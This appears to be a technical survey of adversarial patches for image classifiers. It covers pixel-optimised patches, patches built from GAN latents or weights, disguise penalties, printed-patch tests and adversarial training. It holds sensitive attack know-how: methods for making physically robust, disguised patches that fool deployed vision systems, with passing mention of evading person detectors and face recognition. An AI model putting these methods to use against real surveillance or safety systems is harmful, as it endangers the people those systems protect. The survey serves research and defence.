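# Adversarial patches that target intermediate network features: perturbation-based and generator-based construction

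## Adversarial patches, network features and the ways to build a patch

An adversarial patch is a small, visible image region optimised to make a neural network err when the region appears in its input. For example, a patch printed as a sticker and laid beside a banana can make a program label the scene "toaster" instead of "banana". Patches are a type of adversarial example, an input altered to make a network give a wrong answer. Most adversarial examples change every pixel of an image too slightly for a person to notice, whereas a patch replaces one part of the image and leaves the rest unchanged.

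Some people build adversarial patches to evade or test a deployed system. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) surveys examples such as shirts that hide their wearers from person detectors and spectacle frames that make face-recognition systems identify the wearer as someone else. Others build patches to study the network itself, since a patch that reliably causes one particular error may show which visual patterns the network associates with that answer. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) built patches for this purpose in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*. How much a patch can show about a network depends a good deal on how the patch is built.

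### From pixels to a label

An image classifier takes in an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. *Assessing the Impact of Image Super Resolution on White Blood Cell Classification* (2025) and *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025) both apply ResNet50, a widely used classifier, and describe its layers. Suppose the input is a colour photograph of the banana, 224 pixels on a side. The first layer slides 64 filters over it. Each filter is a small grid of learned weights that gives a high number wherever a certain local pattern occurs, so the layer's output is a 112×112 grid with 64 numbers at each position. Later layers filter those numbers in turn, and the grid shrinks as the number of filters grows, until the output is a 7×7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position. ResNet50 then averages each of the 2,048 numbers over the grid, computes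 1,000 class scores from the averages, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

The intermediate features are the numbers that the network computes between its input and its output. Early ones tend to respond to edges and colours, late ones to larger structures such as the curve of a fruit. A sticker on the table can change the label only by changing these numbers. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) has a convenient way to write this: cut the network at some layer, so that

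$$f(x) = g(h(x)),$$

where $h$ computes the features up to the cut and $g$ computes the prediction from them. If the cut in ResNet50 comes just after the averaging step, $h(x)$ is the list of 2,048 numbers, and $g$ is a single layer of weights followed by the conversion to probabilities.

### The patch of 2017

The toaster sticker comes from Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*. The standard attack at the time started from one image $x$ and a target class $\hat y$, and searched for a nearby image that the classifier would assign to $\hat y$, with a cap on how far any pixel could move. The result was hard to see, but it worked only on that image. Brown and colleagues dropped the cap and confined the change to one region instead. They defined an operator $A(p,x,l,t)$, which applies a transformation $t$ (a rotation or a change of size, say) to a patch $p$ and pastes the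 result onto image $x$ at location $l$. The patch they looked for was the solution of

$$\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log P(\hat y \mid A(p,x,l,t))\big].$$

In words: find the pixel values that give the target class the highest log-probability on average, over random images, random transformations and random locations.

The notebook that Brown and colleagues released builds a patch with a simple procedure. The patch starts as an array of zeros, 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or about 268,000 adjustable numbers. At each step, the code draws a batch of images and pastes the patch into each one at a random position, size (from a tenth of the frame's width to all of it) and rotation (up to 22.5 degrees either way). It runs the classifier on the batch and computes the cross-entropy between the predictions and "toaster", which is the negative of the log-probability above. Then it changes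 the patch's pixel values slightly in the direction that lowers this loss. The classifier's weights stay fixed. Adjusting a patch's pixel values directly in this way is called pixel optimisation.

In the photographed demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence before the sticker was added and "toaster" with 99% confidence afterwards. In a larger, digital test, Brown and colleagues pasted patches at random places into 400 randomly chosen test images for each patch size. The images came from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They optimised one patch jointly on five classifiers, including ResNet50. They optimised another on four and tested it on the fifth to measure transfer, the success of a patch on a network it was not optimised against. As a control, they pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which did far worse than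 the optimised patches. This rules out the explanation that the classifier is correctly reporting a toaster in the scene.

Brown and colleagues attributed the patch's effect to salience. ImageNet gives each photograph a single correct label even when it contains several objects, so a classifier has to learn which object is most salient, and a patch can be more salient than any real object. This is plausible, though the experiments did not test it directly. It also led Brown and colleagues to expect that an object detector, a network that marks and names every object in a scene, would report the sticker as a toaster and still report everything else. Detectors turned out to be more fragile than this suggests. Nguyen and colleagues describe a patch by Lee and Kolter that makes a detector miss all the objects in an image, including those far from the patch. Lee and Kolter optimised for that effect,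 so their result doesn't refute the prediction about a toaster patch, but it does show that a patch can do more than determine which single label an image receives.

Brown and colleagues also made disguised patches, which look like something other than the class they make a classifier predict. They penalised the distance between the patch and a tie-dye pattern, and masked the patch with a peace sign. The disguised patches kept much of their effect on the classifiers.

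### Why the averaging matters

The expectation in the objective is meant to keep the patch effective when the camera moves or the light changes, conditions under which ordinary adversarial examples tend to stop working. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced this technique as Expectation Over Transformation. It includes such changes in the optimisation by drawing fresh transformations at every gradient step and differentiating through them.

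This helps because each gradient step follows the average gradient over a batch. A pixel change that helps against one background but hurts against the others mostly cancels out, while a change that helps nearly everywhere survives. Averaging over images therefore makes the patch universal, meaning that it works on any source image. Averaging over sizes, angles and positions makes it robust to careless placement and changes in camera distance. Printing can be treated as one more random distortion. For their 3D-printed objects, Athalye and colleagues added camera noise, lighting changes and the printer's colour errors to the distribution. A classifier then labelled their printed turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from many viewpoints. The attack worked less well on a printed baseball, which the classifier labelled "espresso" in 59 of 100.

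A patch gets this tolerance only for conditions like those in the sample. Brown and colleagues advise anyone who prints their sticker to keep it within 20 degrees of upright, which is consistent with the 22.5-degree limit in the code. The printed sticker affected a commercial phone app only when it filled much of the frame, possibly, they suggest, because they had not modelled the printer's limits. Later patch-makers usually add penalties to account for such limits. According to *AdvScene* (2026), averaging over transformations is still the common method, often together with a total variation term, which penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and a non-printability score, which penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce.

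Wider averaging has a price. Athalye and colleagues found that the broader the range of transformations, the larger the change an adversarial example needs. *Off the Rails* (2026) offers a more recent case, with a network that plans a car's path: a single universal patch produced collisions in 13.6% of cases, against 38.4% for a digital attack that recomputes its changes for every frame. (The digital attack also escapes the physical limits on a patch, so averaging need not explain the whole gap.)

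### Generators

Patches made by pixel optimisation usually look like brightly coloured noise, because nothing in the objective favours recognisable images. One way to get more recognisable patches is to search only among images that a generator can produce.

A generator is a network that turns a vector, and sometimes a class label, into an image. The kind that matters most for patches comes from the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and estimates the probability that it came from the training data rather than from $G$. Training pursues

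$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))],$$

so that $D$ improves at telling real images from generated ones while $G$ improves at producing images that $D$ accepts. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the pair to the police and a team of counterfeiters. (The word "adversarial" refers here to this contest, and has nothing to do with attacks on classifiers.) Once training ends, a fresh noise vector and one pass through $G$ yield a new image.

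A generator, like a classifier, has internal layers. Its latents are its input vector and the activations it computes on the way to the image. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) searches the latents instead of the pixels because a GAN's images lie close to natural ones, and a small change to the latents usually gives another plausible image. The generator thus supplies a prior, a restriction on which images a construction can or tends to produce. For example, a generator trained on images of flowers will tend to produce flower-like patches.

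The restriction is loose, because latents far from those used in training can produce unrecognizable images. Nguyen and colleagues describe a method that caps the length of the latent vector, and adjusting the cap trades realism against attack strength. The generator doesn't have to be a GAN. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) lists several recent patch attacks that perturb the latents of diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step.

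### What the optimiser adjusts

There are now three things that a patch-maker could adjust, and one notation covers them all. Write $J(p)$ for how badly a patch does on average:

$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\mathrm{loss}(A(p,x,l,t),\, x)\big] + R(p).$$

The loss is low when the attack succeeds, and $R$ collects any penalties on the patch's appearance, such as total variation. Write $G_\theta(u)$ for the image that a generator with weights $\theta$ computes from latents $u$. Then the three searches are

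$$\text{pixels:}\quad \min_p \; J(p)$$

$$\text{latents:}\quad \min_u \; J(G_\theta(u)), \quad \theta \text{ fixed}$$

$$\text{weights:}\quad \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_z\big[J(G_\theta(z))\big]$$

With no penalties and the negative log-probability of "toaster" as the loss, the first line is the 2017 objective.

In the second line, the gradient passes back through the target network, which the patch is meant to fool, to the patch, and then through the generator to the latents. The generator's weights stay fixed. Each run produces one set of latents and therefore one patch, as in pixel optimisation, but the patch is limited to images the generator can make. Casper and colleagues' 2021 paper adjusts the activations in an inner layer of BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet.

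In the third line, the gradient updates the generator's weights, and the average also runs over random input vectors. The trained generator should then turn any fresh $z$ into an adversarial patch, so most of the computation moves to training. *Vax-a-Net* (2020) needed a constant supply of patches to train a classifier against them, and it rejected direct synthesis because one patch could take several minutes. It instead trained a generator that takes a noise vector and a target class and returns a patch. However, training the weights can weaken the prior, because nothing in $J$, except possibly $R$, keeps the generator producing the kind of image it made before.

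Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) compare the second and third searches in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, calling them RFLA-Perturb and RFLA-Gen. RFLA stands for "robust feature-level adversaries". RFLA-Perturb perturbs the latents of a fixed generator and produces one patch per run, while RFLA-Gen fine-tunes the generator's weights to produce a distribution of patches.

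Some methods fit more than one category. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) describes an adversarial generator that outputs a latent perturbation, which the method adds to the latents of a pretrained diffusion model. The diffusion model's decoder then produces the patch, with the model's prior intact.

The search method can vary too, even though all three options for what to adjust may seem to call for gradient descent. *Patch of Invisibility* uses an evolutionary method to search a GAN's latent space. It adds random noise to the current latent vector to generate a population of patches, then uses their scores to estimate which way to move.

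### Where the loss is measured

The second choice concerns the loss inside $J$, and it is independent of the first. Let $x'$ be the image with the patch pasted in. An output loss uses the final prediction, for example

$$\mathrm{loss}(x', x) = -\log g_{\hat y}(h(x')),$$

where $g_{\hat y}$ is the predicted probability of the target class. The clean image $x$ plays no part in it. A feature-space loss stops at the cut and uses $h$ alone:

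$$\mathrm{loss}(x', x) = -\Delta\big(h(x'),\, h(x)\big),$$

with $\Delta$ some measure of distance. Minimising this pushes the features of the patched image as far as possible from those of the clean one, wherever that may lead. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019) mentions two other versions from earlier work on whole-image attacks. One raises as many spurious mid-layer activations as it can. The other pulls the features towards those of a chosen second image, which makes the attack a targeted one.

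Patches trained with an output loss also work through features. The toaster patch has to change $h(x')$, or $g$ would return the same answer as before. An output loss rewards any change in the features that this particular $g$ turns into "toaster", whereas a feature-space loss rewards the change in the features directly, and any change in the prediction follows from it.

Attackers who target features give up control of the prediction mostly so that the patch will transfer to other networks. Two networks trained separately may have different final layers and still compute similar features in earlier layers, so damage to the features of one may carry over to the other. *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2021) credits Zhou and colleagues with first showing that maximising feature distance in the middle layers makes adversarial examples transfer better. An attacker without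 access to the target network's internals can therefore compute the loss on a surrogate, a similar network that can be differentiated, and hope that the patch also works on the target. The alternative is to query the target and use its outputs, as *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) does to build a universal patch against robot-control models. Because the attacker sees only outputs in that case, the loss has to be an output loss.

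The trade-off is different for anyone who wants to learn about a network. An output loss with a target class links the patch to a specific error, such as a prediction of "toaster". A loss that only pushes features away from their clean values doesn't specify an error, so the resulting patch is less informative about the network's learned associations.

The two choices give six combinations.

| What the optimiser adjusts | Output loss | Feature-space loss |
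|---|---|---|
| Pixels of one patch | The toaster patch of Brown and colleagues | A patch against robot-control models; face patches built from pixels |
| Latents, with generator weights fixed | RFLA-Perturb; patches against object detectors from a pretrained GAN | Face patches built from a generator's latents |
| Generator weights | RFLA-Gen; patches against object detectors from a GAN trained along with the patch | Generators of whole-image perturbations, which are not patches |

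The robot-control patch comes from *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025). Both kinds of detector patch come from *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner, 2022). That paper's jointly trained GAN is an imperfect fit for the bottom row, because the method keeps adjusting the patch's own noise vector while the weights change.

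The face patches appear twice because Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models*, built them both by adjusting pixels and by adjusting a generator's latents, using the same loss. The main pixel version starts from the attacker's own face and takes smoothed gradient steps, while the latent version starts from a random latent vector and uses a different optimiser, so a difference in their results may not come only from the choice between pixels and latents. These patches also show that the columns can overlap. A face-recognition network returns a feature vector for each photograph, and the system uses the distance between two vectors to decide whether the photographs show the same person. The loss uses that distance, so it is a feature-space loss, even though the vector is the network's final output.

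### Two ambiguous terms

"Feature-level" has two meanings in this literature. Casper and colleagues (2021) use it for attacks that alter a generator's internal features, in the hope that the patch will show something a person can describe, such as coloured circles or an eye. *DANAA* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) and *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* (2022) use it for attacks aimed at the hidden layers of the target network. An attack can fit one meaning without the other, since RFLA-Perturb alters a generator's features but uses an output loss, while the patch of Lu and colleagues targets hidden layers without using a generator.

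The term "generator-based" can also be confusing. RFLA-Perturb and RFLA-Gen both use a generator, so when "perturbation-based" and "generator-based" refer to these two methods, the difference is whether the generator's weights are fixed or trained. Elsewhere, similar terms separate attacks that work on pixels from attacks that use a generative model. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) divides the field into optimisation-based attacks, which refine a perturbation step by step for each image, and generation-based attacks, which train a generator and then need only a single pass through it. RFLA-Perturb fits neither category well because it refines one patch step by step using a generator that someone else has already trained.

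## Patches made by perturbing the latents of a fixed generator

RFLA-Perturb originated in a paper that Casper and colleagues posted in 2021 and presented at NeurIPS in 2022. They wanted adversarial examples that would teach people something about the network. Ordinary ones rarely do, because they look like faint noise and reveal little about why the network is so easy to fool.

Casper and colleagues drew on animals for a better approach. The ringlet butterfly has eye-like spots on its wings that startle many predators against many backgrounds, and anyone can describe them. Casper and colleagues looked for patterns with the same properties that would fool an image classifier. A person should be able to describe the pattern, and it should work in enough different scenes for the description to hold generally. Animal mimicry can even fool a classifier directly. The mimic octopus copies the banding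 of a sea snake but not its shape, and a ResNet50 classified a photograph of one as a sea snake.

The experiments date from 2021 and 2022 and targeted ImageNet classifiers, mostly a ResNet50. The attacker has full access to the target network's weights, and so can compute gradients. The change can be as visible as the attacker likes, but it can affect only a small, fixed portion of the image or of the generator's latents. An attack succeeds when the network's label differs from the one a person would give.

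### From the generator to the classifier

BigGAN computes an image by passing a noise vector and a vector that specifies an ImageNet class through a stack of blocks. Early blocks compute a coarse grid of features, later blocks enlarge and refine it, and a final layer converts it to pixels. Casper and colleagues perturbed the outputs of the blocks, after the operation that sets negative numbers to zero. They found that the attacks worked better if they also perturbed BigGAN's inputs slightly.

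For a patch, one step of the optimisation runs as follows:

1. BigGAN's early layers compute features from a noise vector and a class vector.
2. The code applies the current perturbation $\delta$ to those features, and the remaining layers turn the result into a small square image, the patch.
3. The code distorts the patch at random and pastes it into a photograph at a random location.
4. The classifier computes class probabilities for the patched photograph, and the code computes a loss from them.
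5. The gradient of the loss passes back along the same path, and the optimiser changes $\delta$ slightly to lower the loss.

The next step uses fresh photographs, distortions and locations.

Write $G_1$ for the part of the generator before the perturbation and $G_2$ for the part after it. Leaving out the small changes to the inputs, and treating the perturbation as a simple addition, the patch is

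$$p = G_2\big(G_1(z, c) + \delta\big),$$

where $z$ is the noise vector and $c$ the class vector. If $x'$ is the patched photograph, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\delta\,\mathrm{loss} = J_G^\top\, J_A^\top\, \nabla_{x'}\,\mathrm{loss}.$$

Here $J_A$ holds the derivatives of the photograph's pixels with respect to the patch's pixels, and $J_G$ holds the derivatives of the patch's pixels with respect to $\delta$. The formula runs from right to left. Backpropagation through the classifier gives a gradient for every pixel of the photograph. Multiplying by $J_A^\top$ discards the gradients outside the patch and carries the rest back through the distortion, giving a gradient for each pixel of the patch. Pixel optimisation stops there and updates the pixels. Latent perturbation also multiplies by $J_G^\top$ to get a gradient for the generator's features.

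The generator's prior acts through that last multiplication, which removes any part of the pixel gradient that a small change in $\delta$ cannot produce. For example, adding a fine speckle to the patch might raise the probability of the target class fastest, but if no small change to the generator's features produces that speckle, it adds nothing to the update.

The choice of layer determines how tightly this restricts the patch. An inner layer of BigGAN holds many more numbers than its input vector, so perturbing it can produce images that no ordinary input would. In *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*, Doan, Xue and colleagues instead trained a GAN on pictures of flowers from Google Images, then froze it and adjusted only its 128-number input vector. The resulting patches look like flowers. Targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers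 succeeded more than 95% of the time, and a patch found using 100 sample images also worked across the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set.

Patches from a flower generator will mostly look like flowers, whatever the target class. BigGAN, however, was trained to generate all the ImageNet classes, including whichever one the attacker targets. If the target is "pufferfish", generating a pufferfish may be an easy way to lower the loss.

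### The objective

Casper and colleagues handle this problem with penalties. Their first equation, in slightly shorter notation, defines the search:

$$\min_\delta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[L_{\text{x-ent}}(C(a),\, y_{\text{targ}}) + L_{\text{reg}}(a)\big], \qquad a = A(x,\delta,t,l).$$

The average runs over source images $x$, transformations $t$ and locations $l$. The function $A$ now runs the generator with the perturbation $\delta$, as well as pasting the patch, and returns the finished adversarial image $a$. $C$ is the target classifier and $y_{\text{targ}}$ is the target class. The cross-entropy $L_{\text{x-ent}}$ is the same output loss as in the 2017 objective, and the averaging has the same purpose.

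For patches, the transformations are colour changes, blur, noise, rotation and changes of perspective, which roughly cover what happens to a printed patch in front of a camera. The choice of source images also affects what the patch can reveal about the network. If the images come from all classes, the patch has to work on any of them, but if they are all bees, it only has to make the network classify bees as the target class, and it may reveal how the network distinguishes the two classes.

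The second equation defines the penalties on the adversarial image:

$$L_{\text{reg}}(a) = \lambda_1 \mathrm{TV}(a) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{logistic}}\big[D(P(a))\big] + \lambda_3 H\big[C'(P(a))\big] - \lambda_4 L_{\text{x-ent}}\big[C'(P(a)),\, y_{\text{targ}}\big]$$

Each $\lambda$ is a weight that sets how much its term counts. The total variation term is in every version of the attack. A common formula for it is

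$$\mathrm{TV}(a) = \sum_{i,j} |a_{i+1,j} - a_{i,j}| + |a_{i,j+1} - a_{i,j}|,$$

which is large for speckle and small for smooth areas of colour.

### Disguise

The other three terms are optional and together produce a disguised patch. They all use $P(a)$, which crops the patch from the adversarial image and enlarges it, so that the penalties apply to the patch as a separate image.

The $\lambda_2$ term applies $D$, BigGAN's discriminator, to the enlarged patch and is low when $D$ classifies the patch as a real image. $D$ normally takes a class along with the image, but Casper and colleagues gave it a uniform mixture of all classes, so the term favours realism without favouring any particular subject.

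The term with $\lambda_3$ uses an auxiliary classifier $C'$. If $q_k$ is the probability that $C'$ gives to class $k$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k.$$

Entropy is zero when all the probability falls on one class, and about 6.9 when it spreads evenly over 1,000 classes. Low entropy therefore means the patch looks distinctly like one thing. The optimisation can settle on any class.

The target class must be excluded, and the term with $\lambda_4$ does this. Because of the minus sign, it equals $\lambda_4 \log q_{\text{targ}}$, which falls as $C'$ gives the target class less probability. For example, if that probability drops from 0.5 to 0.005, the logarithm drops from about −0.7 to −5.3. The term has no lower limit, so if $\lambda_4$ is too large, removing every trace of the target could matter more than fooling the classifier.

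The auxiliary classifier can be the target network itself, but Casper and colleagues got more interpretable patches from classifiers that were adversarially trained, meaning trained on data that included adversarial examples. This makes sense because the optimiser will exploit $C'$ as readily as $C$. An ordinary classifier might confidently classify a patch as a crane when no person could see one in it, and the patch would then satisfy the penalty without being usefully disguised.

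These penalties matter because patches tend to look like their targets. *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (2021), which studies defences on the smaller Tiny ImageNet dataset, shows several strong patches of this kind. One makes a classifier mistake a chimpanzee for an orange and looks like an orange. Another produces the class "fire salamander" and has the animal's characteristic texture. These patches also show that recognisable patterns don't always require a generator. Someone studying a network learns little from finding that it associates oranges with "orange", and would learn more from a disguised patch that produces "orange" without looking like one. The disguise is therefore meant to help the person studying the network, not to fool people.

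This objective requires the same picture to produce the target class when it is small and sits in a scene, and another class when it fills the frame. Investigators hope the optimisation will find a feature that belongs to another class but that the network links to the target. A less helpful solution relies on size. Casper and colleagues discuss a patch with the target "pufferfish" that both people and the target network classify as a crane when it is large. Its colouring and patterning also resemble a pufferfish, and when the patch shrinks, the fine detail that makes it a crane may fade while the pufferfish colouring remains. In that case the disguise works partly because of the difference in scale, and the patch is weaker evidence that the network confuses crane features with pufferfish features.

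They point out that anyone who already knows the target will find traces of it more easily. A reader who sees the crane next to the word "pufferfish" has that advantage. Still, their judgement that the disguises generally work is subjective. They ran no study of how people see the patches, whereas Doan and colleagues ran a large user study of whether their flower patches looked natural.

### Patch, region, generalised patch and channel

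A patch is only one way to get the generator's altered features into an image. Casper and colleagues tried four.

In a *patch* attack, the generator produces a complete square image, which the code pastes into a photograph. The patch is a quarter of the photograph's width and height, so it covers 1/16 of the area.

A *region* attack alters part of an image while BigGAN is generating it, so it needs no pasting step. At one layer, the attack replaces a square block of the feature grid with learned values, across all channels (the numbers the layer holds at each position). The block covers an eighth of the latent and stays in the same place throughout. The remaining layers process the altered features together with their surroundings, so the change can blend into the scene. However, the scene itself has to come from the generator.

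*Generalised patches* remove that restriction. The procedure runs a region attack, then compares the adversarial image with the original pixel by pixel. It smooths the differences with a Gaussian filter, keeps the 10% of pixels that changed most, and cuts out that part of the adversarial image. The cut-out can have any shape, and the code can paste it anywhere in a photograph like an ordinary patch.

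Region attacks and generalised patches used only blur and horizontal flips as random transformations, which were milder than those for square patches. The loss also penalised perceptual distance from the original image, which keeps the change subtle.

A *channel* attack alters some of the channels at every position of the grid, like altering only the red in a photograph. It tends to change textures across the whole image. Making one for a single image was very easy, but making a universal one was difficult, even though the attack could alter a quarter of the latent instead of an eighth. Casper and colleagues instead made attacks that work on any generated image of one source class. Perhaps a texture that turns one class into another depends too much on what is already in the image to work on every image.

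The square patch was generally the most successful of the four. It is also the only one that a person could print and use without first running a region attack. Most of the remaining measurements concern this patch.

### Which parts of the method matter

To find out what each component contributed, Casper and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes components and measures the effect. It had seven conditions:

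| Condition | Generator | Realism term | Entropy term | Not-the-target term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| No generator | no | yes | yes | yes |
| No discriminator | yes | no | yes | yes |
| No entropy | yes | yes | no | yes |
| No patch cross-entropy | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Generator only | yes | no | no | no |
| Pixel optimisation, as in 2017 | no | no | no | no |

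All seven conditions used patches covering 1/16 of the image against a ResNet50, with the same total variation penalty and random transformations. Every patch began as an image generated by BigGAN, even in the two conditions that then adjusted pixels. The pixel baseline therefore differs somewhat from the notebook of Brown and colleagues, where the patch starts as an array of zeros.

In each condition, the experimenters made universal patches for randomly chosen target classes until they had 250 disguised ones. A patch counted as disguised if the ResNet50, shown the patch alone, gave it a label other than the target. They then pasted each disguised patch into 100 source images and averaged the probability that the ResNet50 assigned to the target class. The two measures for each condition are the share of all attempts that passed the disguise test and the distribution of this average probability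 among the patches that passed.

Of the seven conditions, pixel optimisation was the least effective at fooling the network and had the third-lowest disguise rate. Some of the others also did worse than another condition on both measures. Among the rest, better disguise came with somewhat lower confidence, and users can adjust this trade-off through the $\lambda$ weights. Confidence varied widely within every condition, largely because some target classes are much easier to reach than others.

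Neither measure shows whether a patch looks realistic. As a stand-in for human judgement, Casper and colleagues recorded how confidently another classifier, Inception-v3, recognised the patch's disguise class. The full method and the version without the discriminator term produced the patches that scored best. If the proxy is fair, the discriminator added little, and most of the realism came from the generator and the two classifier-based terms. The proxy is imperfect because adversarial examples are good at raising a classifier's confidence, although nobody had optimised these patches against Inception-v3.

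Two baselines used natural images as patches. The first used a photograph of the target class, shrunk to patch size, and the mean confidence in the target was 0.0024. The second used a piece from the centre of such a photograph, and the mean was 0.0018. A classifier that spread its probability evenly over 1,000 classes would give each one 0.001, so a small picture of the target has little effect. These baselines extend the 2017 toaster control from a single object to random classes. They show that a patch has to contain something stronger than an ordinary view of the target, even where traces of the target remain visible in it. Whether that is a feature of another class or an exaggerated feature of the target remains unclear.

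### Why would a restricted search do better?

The poor result for pixel optimisation is odd at first sight. Any image that the generator can produce is also a possible setting of the pixels. In the notation used earlier, this means that

$$\min_p J(p) \;\le\; \min_u J(G_\theta(u)).$$

For the same loss, the best pixel patch must be at least as good as the best patch from the generator. The last two conditions in the ablation use the same loss, so pixel optimisation must have missed better patches in its search space.

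One likely reason is that changing a generator's inner features alters a whole shape or texture at once, while a pixel gradient tends to favour fine patterns, which blur, noise and the total variation penalty then suppress. Using identical settings may also have suited one search better, since a good step size for latents isn't necessarily good for pixels. The disguise test could also discard the strongest pixel patches, if those strong enough to dominate a scene often get the target label when shown alone. The ablation doesn't separate these explanations.

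Other results give some support to the view that a generator helps the search itself. Pavlitskaya and colleagues report that, on the same images, the flower patches had up to three times the success rate of LaVAN, an earlier method that produces noisy patches. When Doan and colleagues adapted their method for cases where the patch needn't look natural, it produced patches that covered only 2% of the image and beat existing methods by up to 44%.

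With the settings, small patches and ResNet50 target used in this ablation, searching through BigGAN produced stronger disguised patches than adjusting pixels did. This doesn't show that pixel patches are weak in general.

The patches also differed in how easily a person could interpret them. Casper and colleagues built one patch of each type to make the network classify bees as flies. The pixel patch contained high-frequency patterns but no coherent object. The generator's patch showed coloured balls, a feature that a person can describe and then test, for instance by pasting a picture of a traffic light beside a bee.

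### Printed patches

Casper and colleagues printed ten preselected disguised patches and photographed them with nine kinds of object, including a backpack, a banana, a spatula and a toaster. Across the 90 photographs, the mean confidence in the target class was 0.312 (standard deviation 0.318). In one successful case, the crane patch beside a pair of sunglasses produced the label "pufferfish".

The mean of 0.312 is more than a hundred times what shrunken natural images achieved in the digital test, so much of the effect carries over to printed patches. But the spread is as large as the mean, which for a quantity between zero and one implies a mixture of clear successes and near-complete failures. The 90 photographs also aren't independent trials, because they reuse ten patches and nine types of object. The patches were not a random sample, so the figures describe what the method can do after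 some selection rather than what a typical run would give.

This is hard to compare with the earlier sticker demonstration, in which "toaster" reached 99%, because that demonstration showed one patch in one scene, and the patch did not have to be disguised.

### Transfer to a network outside the optimisation

The main method requires gradients from the target network. Casper and colleagues also tested attacks without this access by optimising patches and generalised patches on an ensemble of other networks and then applying them to a ResNet50. The ensemble contained AlexNet, VGG19, Inception-v3, DenseNet121, a vision transformer and two adversarially trained ResNet50s. The rest of the setup was the same, including the random target classes and the disguise terms.

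Many of the attacks failed. A "sizable fraction" reached a mean confidence above 0.1 on randomly chosen images, and the examples shown are the best five of 64. Although a confidence of 0.1 is often too low to change the label, it is about 40 times the natural-image baseline, so the patches clearly exploited something that the networks share. The test was also easier than a fully blind one, because two members of the ensemble had the target's architecture, though with different weights.

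Doan and colleagues likewise report that flower patches optimised on one ImageNet classifier work on others. Both groups hoped that a patch would exploit features common to many classifiers, but neither used a loss on a surrogate's intermediate features to encourage this.

### Training a network against the patches

If these attacks expose faulty associations, training on them might remove some. Casper and colleagues tested this on five pairs of similar classes. For each pair and each type of attack, they built a set of 1,024 images, half from each class and half with an adversarial perturbation. Each class included both perturbed and unperturbed images so that the network couldn't learn to classify images by whether they contained a patch. They then trained the target network on these images as a binary classifier. The table gives the resulting gains in accuracy, where 0.10 means ten percentage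 points.

| Pair of classes | Channel | Region | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great white shark and grey whale | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Alligator and crocodile | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Lion and tiger | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Frying pan and wok | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Scuba diver and snorkel | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Mean | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

The average gain in accuracy over all three attacks was 42 points. The gain was largest for patches, but patches aren't necessarily the easiest attack to defend against, since the gain also depends on the network's starting accuracy. Accuracy can't exceed one, so a gain of 0.69 implies a starting accuracy of at most 0.31, which is worse than guessing between two classes. Half of the images had no perturbation, and a network that classified those correctly would score at least 0.5. The published differences therefore make most sense if they refer only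 to the perturbed images, or if the network had often chosen a third class.

These results show that a network that has to distinguish two classes can learn to resist attacks of a kind it has seen. The experiment doesn't test whether an attacker could succeed by running the optimisation again on the retrained network. It also doesn't cover all 1,000 classes at once, which would require far more patches.

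### Computing time and screening

Casper and colleagues estimate that the whole project took fewer than 400 hours of computation, mostly on Nvidia K80 graphics processors with 12 gigabytes of memory. They don't break this down by patch, but the ablation alone required at least 1,750 disguised patches (seven sets of 250), so even if it used all 400 hours, each patch took under 14 minutes on average. Their released notebook lets a user start making attacks in less than ten minutes. Its instructions advise running several trials every time because success varies.

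That advice reflects the main practical limit. Each additional aim, such as making a patch universal, printable or disguised, lowers the success rate and lengthens the optimisation. Someone then has to screen the patches to find the ones that work. A few hours of this is no obstacle for someone examining a handful of errors, but it could become a bottleneck for adversarial training, which needs many patches.

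The generator also limits what patches the method can make. Even well-disguised patches often had the slightly unnatural forms typical of GAN images, so a person or a program might still detect them. A pattern that BigGAN draws badly may never appear in a patch, even if the target network responds strongly to it. Casper and colleagues expected better generators to help, and suggested training a discriminator specifically to tell adversarial features from natural ones, then optimising the features against it.

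Later work uses diffusion models as the generator. Of the diffusion-based patch attacks covered in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, one combines an object detector's loss with averaging over transformations so that the patch still works when printed. Another perturbs the frequencies of the latents at the last denoising step, and a third restricts the perturbation to a masked area so that a user can choose the patch's style. All of them still run a separate search for each patch.

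## From patch to natural image: testing which features fool the network

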